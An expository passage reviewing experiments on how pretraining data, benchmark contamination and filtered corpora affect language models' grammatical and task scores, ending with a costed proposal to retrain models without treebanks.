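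The jury then graded five systems by the same rules as the students, without knowing which model had written each answer. According to Sánchez and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70 needed for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among the 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The other three systems, all built on smaller open models, scored below the 35.3 needed for an honourable mention.

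This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can work out unfamiliar grammar without having seen the test. The models may still have seen the languages before. One of the five was Komnzo, spoken in Papua New Guinea, whose published grammar is among the 18 that Yang and colleagues took from GitHub. The jury noticed that the Komnzo problem was relatively easier for models than for students. With only five problems, that could well be chance. Sánchez and colleagues also found that the models' knowledge of the languages didn't significantly help them solve the problems.

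Unlike BLiMP or a tagging test, the olympiad also provides the examples needed to learn each rule. A high score therefore shows that a model can find grammatical patterns in a prompt, not that it learned the grammar of any language in pretraining. Even when a problem is new, pretraining on linguistics textbooks and old olympiad papers helps a model find the right sort of rule.

In an open competition on the same problems, teams ran small models, mostly with 14 billion parameters, for up to 30 minutes on a single graphics card. Sánchez and colleagues report that training these models further on past olympiad problems didn't help at all. Labelled examples of the task seem to have helped less than better handling of the output, which helped the winning team more than double the score of the organisers' baseline with the same model. Larger models might benefit more from the extra training.

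## Training models with data added or removed

All the tests so far start from a finished model, so they can't show how it would have scored without some part of its training data. To find out, researchers have to train two models, one with that part and one without, and compare their scores. Both models should start from the same random weights, receive the rest of the text in the same order and train for the same length of time. A small difference in scores can still be due to chance, because models trained on identical text from different starting weights don't score exactly the same. Careful researchers therefore train several pairs, or check whether removing an equal amount of random text has the same effect.

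### Memorising a label and using it

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained BERT on 60 million tokens of Wikipedia with labelled sentences from SST-5 mixed in. SST-5 consists of film-review sentences with five labels, from very negative to very positive. The mixture included 1,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences, while another 1,000 test sentences stayed out. They then trained the model further on the same training sentences and computed two differences:

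memorisation = accuracy at filling in a hidden label before the further training, seen − unseen test sentences

exploitation = accuracy on the task after the further training, seen − unseen test sentences

When the labelled data appeared 200 times, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. But with 100 copies among 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than one. When the labelled sentences came only in the first third of pretraining, exploitation reached 17 points and was higher than memorisation. A model may therefore recite labels without using them, or benefit from labels it recites badly, so completion tests are a poor guide to how much contamination has raised a score.

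The comparison also doesn't measure what the model learned about the task in general from the leaked training sentences, because that would raise its accuracy on both groups of test sentences and cancel out in the subtraction. GPT-NeoX may have had this kind of help with tagging from treebanks other than the one used in the test. Measuring this help requires a second model that never saw the labelled data.

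### Leaked text and leaked answers

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They left this data unchanged for some models. For others, they added either the text of the test items or that text together with the test's prompts and correct answers. They averaged the scores over three runs.

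| Test | Nothing added | Text added | Text and answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, positive or negative reviews (accuracy) | 48.3% | 54.9% | 51.0% |
| MMLU, exam questions (accuracy) | 22.9% | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension (F1) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| News summaries (overlap with human summaries) | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of leak improve scores and that leaked answers generally improve them more. Only the last two rows are good evidence for this. A model that called every SST-2 review positive would score 55.8%, and guessing on MMLU would score 25%, so none of these models showed any ability at either task. On SQuAD and the summaries, adding the text with its answers improved scores two to three times as much as adding the text alone.

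On three of the tests, scores rose at first as the number of copies increased, but began to fall at around 10 copies and were sometimes below the clean model's at 20.

The same study casts doubt on a check that developers often report. They sort test items into "clean" and "dirty" ones by how many word sequences each shares with the corpus, and if the model does about equally well on both, they conclude that contamination didn't matter. Jiang and colleagues tried this on the model trained with the SQuAD answers. It scored 9.9 on the clean questions and 10.2 on the dirty ones, although its training data contained the answers to both.

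### Larger models and translation

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, ran a much bigger experiment on translation, using models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and 325 billion tokens of training text. They first searched the text for their test items and removed the roughly 10% they found from the tests. Then they inserted test sentences from a 2023 translation competition into the text, using the original sentence, its translation, or both together. They also varied the number of copies (1, 10 or 100) and when in training they appeared.

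BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one. Leaking both the source text and its translation raised BLEU by up to about 9 points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much. Leaking only one of the two had small and inconsistent effects, which fits the view that source-text overlap does little harm when the text doesn't contain the answer.

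The effect faded as training went on. In one case, a spike of about 70 BLEU shrank to about 40 after another 100,000 training steps. Late exposure therefore left a larger final effect than early exposure, and copies spread evenly through training left the largest. Kocyigit and colleagues cite Magar and Schwartz for a similar pattern, but in that study exploitation was highest after early exposure and absent after late exposure. The learning rate may explain part of the conflict. In Magar and Schwartz's BERT experiment it fell steadily, so the last examples hardly changed the weights. When they kept it constant, late exposure had more effect.

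To check whether the models had simply become better translators, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested them on sentences from the 2024 competition, which they had not leaked. The gains on the leaked test were up to 26 BLEU points larger, so most of the inflation came from remembering particular items. The leaked pairs did improve translation of the new sentences somewhat, and this smaller gain is the effect of task-data contamination. It is weak evidence about how much tagged text would help with tagging, because the training text already included 16 billion tokens of translations, and about 9,500 more examples could teach the models little about the task. A few thousand treebank lines could matter more in a corpus with little other tagged text.

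In another test, they leaked translations from three languages they had kept out of the corpus, including Yoruba and Wolof. Even with 100 copies, no score reached 2 BLEU. At this scale, a model apparently needs some command of a language before leaked answers help. But all these results come from a single starting point and data order, so the scores for individual languages are less reliable than the overall trends.

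Later work suggests the effect is less permanent, but also harder to rule out. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that models can forget leaked benchmark questions as training continues, although questions repeated 144 times still had a significant effect after much more training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), the gap between contaminated and clean models almost vanished when pretraining resumed on fresh text. The training that usually follows pretraining then revived the gap, and scores rose by up to 4 points. Comparing base models could therefore miss contamination that affects the finished chatbot.

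These studies mostly add test items to the training data, while the question about GPT-NeoX concerns other examples of the same task. Palavalli and colleagues tested the two separately by dividing each dataset into three equal parts, one of which supplied related examples that were not in the test. For summarisation, those examples helped about as much as the test items. But the experiment gave an already pretrained GPT-2 extra training, and Kocyigit and colleagues warn that exposure so late may exaggerate the effect.

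### A dial for memorisation

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, keep the data the same and change how strongly training encourages a model to memorise it. They combine two measures of error:

L = (1 − α) × L_standard + α × L_sharpened

L_standard is the usual training loss, the negative log probability of each correct next token. L_sharpened is the same loss after dividing the model's raw token scores by 0.1. This makes the differences between scores ten times larger, so the loss can be large even when the correct token scores only slightly below another. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and higher values push the model harder to be certain about its training text.

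Zhang and Emami applied this to six models and five question-answering benchmarks. They added 50 questions with answers from each benchmark to the training data and held out 950. Accuracy on the seen questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the unseen ones hardly changed. For GPT-2 Small on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, increasing α from 0 to 0.6 raised accuracy from 63.5% to 73.2% on the seen questions and from 63.2% to 64.8% on the unseen ones.

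Some of the figures need checking, since elsewhere the paper gives 45.8%, not 63.2%, for what seems to be the same model on the same unseen questions with α at 0. Zhang and Emami also appear to interpret one of the supporting measures in the wrong direction. The measure is the model's *perplexity* on unseen text minus its perplexity on seen text, and perplexity is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. They take a smaller gap as a sign of more memorisation, but memorising the seen text should make the gap larger.

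If the method works, it would suit grammar tests well. A researcher could train several models with different values of α on a corpus that contains half of BLiMP's pairs. If accuracy rose on those pairs but not on the other half, memorising sentences would not explain a model's accuracy on the other half. However, changing α can only add to the memorisation that ordinary training already produces, so the method can't show what a model would know if it had memorised nothing.

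### Deleting "a beautiful five days"

Other researchers take linguistic evidence out of the corpus. Warstadt (2023) suggested in a seminar talk that this could show why pretrained models usually adopt a grammatical rule when the examples also fit a simpler rule about word order, while models trained from scratch usually don't. Pretraining might have given the models a general preference for grammatical rules, or they may have learned this particular rule directly, since pretraining text contains sentences that fit only the grammatical rule. Filtering out those sentences and training again would distinguish between the two explanations.

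In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained small models on a corpus with and without phrases like "a beautiful five days". The construction is odd because *a* normally goes with a singular noun. It's also rare, with 2,448 examples in the corpus, whose 100 million words are meant to match the amount of language a person might encounter while growing up. Misra and Mahowald replaced the deleted text with other sentences to keep the corpus the same size.

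The test had 2,027 new examples, each with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". To compare phrases C of different lengths, they used

score(C) = (1 / |C|) × log [ p(C | preceding text) ÷ p_frequency(C) ]

where |C| is the phrase's length and p_frequency(C) is its probability based only on how common each word is. This stops a phrase from winning just because its words are frequent. The model passed an item if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty ones.

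Accuracy was about 70% with the full corpus and 47% without the construction. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, or (½)⁴, which treats the four comparisons as independent. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model that scored the five phrases at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. The 47% is still far above 20%, so the models learned something about a construction they had never seen.

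To find out where this knowledge came from, Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions. Deleting phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural amount as one thing, made new examples of the construction 36.5% less likely on average. Deleting a larger amount of random text had much less effect. This is good evidence that the models had generalised from one construction to another.

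The models may have learned partly from a simpler pattern. Adjectives follow *a* or *an* about 15 times as often as numerals do, which by itself favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". When Misra and Mahowald removed text until adjectives and numerals were equally common after *a* or *an*, scores fell about as much as in the other deletions that had an effect. Even a model that only counts sequences of up to four words was sensitive to this change. But that kind of model failed every item of the full test, so counts of short word sequences can't explain the 47%.

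The filter could have missed a few examples, since it found 17 out of 18 in a sample checked by hand. Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the examples with a made-up word order, such as "five beautiful a days", to see how much a model could learn from so few. The change made almost no difference, so any leftover examples probably didn't matter either.

### Filtering for fifteen phenomena

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to 15 phenomena from BLiMP in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. For each phenomenon, they wrote a filter to remove matching sentences from a corpus of English Wikipedia text and trained new models on the rest. According to Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who reused the filters in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removing all these direct examples generally had only a modest effect on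 BLiMP scores.

The result depends on what counts as direct evidence. Some of the filters, including the one for agreement between determiner and noun, remove a construction only when it contains words from BLiMP's vocabulary. *Products* isn't in that vocabulary, so Dai and colleagues count "those products" as indirect evidence for "this sketch", though most people would call it a direct example of the same rule. Results from a model trained on the filtered text can therefore show that it extends the rule to new words, but not that it could work out the rule without examples.

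Dai and colleagues wanted to know which of the remaining sentences the models had learned from. They estimated how much leaving out each training sentence would change a model's preference for the correct sentences in BLiMP:

change from leaving out sentence i ≈ (1 / N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ measures how the error on sentence i changes with each model weight, and q does the same for the error on the BLiMP pairs. H describes the curvature of the overall training error, which researchers can only approximate in practice. Roughly, a sentence gets a high score if learning it moves the weights in a direction that improves the BLiMP result.

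For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that the filter had not caught, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12, and it appeared for every phenomenon in all five models. The removed sentences tended to share part of the phenomenon's structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for a test of whether *themselves* can refer to a subject containing a relative clause.

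These drops don't measure how much grammar the models lost. Dai and colleagues chose which sentences to remove because they favoured the correct answers, so the remaining text favours those answers less. Removing heads from a record of coin tosses would similarly make a fair coin look biased. The effect was largest where the models had learned least. On one type of question, accuracy was only 31% before any removal, so there was little knowledge to lose. Dai and colleagues accept that in such cases the removal may only have shifted preferences about BLiMP's templates. The sentences they used to choose what to remove were different from the test sentences, but both sets came from the same templates.

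The evidence for learning from indirect examples is also mixed. Dai and colleagues cite *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) as finding only weak generalisation. Still, a corpus with the obvious examples deleted clearly contains much that a model can use.

### A language with no hidden evidence

Researchers who train a model on an artificial language know exactly what the training data contains. For *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) invented 250 words and divided them into five classes. A word from class M always came before one from class N, and a word from class P before one from class Q. Words from the fifth class filled the other positions. The researchers set aside a tenth of the sequences for testing. Each possible pair occurred only once in the data,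 so the test pairs never occurred in training, although every word in them did.

Every test pair has a count of zero, so counting pairs of words would be useless here. Yet after a word from M, the models soon gave nearly all the probability to words from N. The two larger models did this within about 1,000 training steps, or eight passes through the data. The models had learned which words belong together from the words' neighbours alone, without labels.

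A second language made it possible to measure memorisation separately. Its sentences had six words, with ten choices for each position and two permitted word orders. A model that knew the grammar perfectly but had no memory of particular sentences would give each one a probability of 1 in 2 million, so

−log₂ p = log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits

A figure below 20.93 for training sentences must come from memorising them. Early in training, the figures for training sentences and new sentences fell together towards this value. Later, in the two larger models, the figure for training sentences fell below it while the figure for new sentences rose above it. The models first learned the grammar and then increasingly memorised the data, which made them worse at new sentences.

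That order gives some support to the view that models learn grammar from ordinary text, but the setting was very favourable. All the words in a class were equally common and behaved identically, whereas an English word like *fish* can be a noun or a verb. The models were also tiny, and the memorisation came after many repetitions. In the first language, the longest runs went through the data 4,000 times. The study shows that a neural network can form word classes without labels, but it doesn't show how the network would learn that people call one of them VERB.

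### Taking out the treebanks

No published study appears to have removed treebanks and tag descriptions from a pretraining corpus and then repeated the tagging test. Such a study would need at least four versions of the corpus.

| Corpus | What the researchers remove |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No tagged text | Treebank files and words tagged in any other notation |
| No tagged text or descriptions | The same, plus tagset manuals and explanations of the tags |
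| Control | An equal amount of similar files without linguistic labels |

More text of the same general kind would replace whatever was removed. The control matters because treebanks are tables, and training on any tables may help a model follow the format of a tagging prompt. Each model would then tag GUM, the treebank in the original test, with each of three label sets (UD's tags, their English names, and integers). If the model trained on the third corpus does worse than the control model, the pattern across label sets would show what models had learned from the labelled data.

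| Scores with UD's tags | Scores with integers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Stay the same | The labelled data taught the names of the tags, but not the classes |
| Fall | Fall | The labelled data also helped the model sort words into classes |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | The model didn't need the labelled data |

The fall with UD's tags would directly measure the benefit that Blevins and colleagues tried to estimate from their 5.4-point gap. Ambiguous words such as *fish* should again be scored separately.

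Finding all the labelled text would be the hardest part, since the search for tags between tabs misses other notations. A filter can also be too broad. Jiang and colleagues removed documents that shared word sequences with their tests, cutting from 3% to over 20% of the text, and saw no consistent effect on scores, probably because most of those documents were unrelated to the tests.

The researchers could adapt Misra and Mahowald's check by making up a set of tags, planting a few hundred lines that use them, and seeing whether the model learns what they mean. If it doesn't, a similar number of missed treebank lines probably wouldn't matter much. Training on a fifth corpus, without dictionaries and school grammars, would be a stricter test.

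Blevins and colleagues ruled out retraining because of the cost, but the experiment doesn't need a model as big as GPT-NeoX. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, tagged words almost as accurately. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The estimates below assume one pass through the Pile's 286 billion tokens, three runs for each of the four corpora, and Nvidia H100 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations per second and cost $2 per hour.

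| Size of model | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 12 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 150 | 1,800 | $3,600 |
| 6 billion | 7,150 | 86,000 | $170,000 |
| 20 billion | 23,800 | 286,000 | $570,000 |

A real project would take more than this, since small models rarely use the hardware so efficiently and somebody has to build the filters. But Dai and colleagues trained 270 models in about 5,700 GPU-hours, so a university group could easily run the smallest version. Its model would be good enough to show an effect, since the GPT-Neo model of that size tagged most words correctly.

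Starting several runs from a shared checkpoint could save more computation. Kocyigit and colleagues cut theirs by 53.6% this way. For the treebank experiment, the shared part of training would have to contain no labelled text. In the full version, all the labelled text would therefore come late in training, which might exaggerate its effect.

A pilot with a small model could still miss an effect, because a large model may learn things from treebank lines that a small one doesn't. Leaked translations, for example, helped the 8-billion-parameter model far more than the 1-billion-parameter one. If removing the treebank lines lowered the small model's score, that would be useful to know right away, but otherwise someone would still have to run the 6-billion-parameter version.
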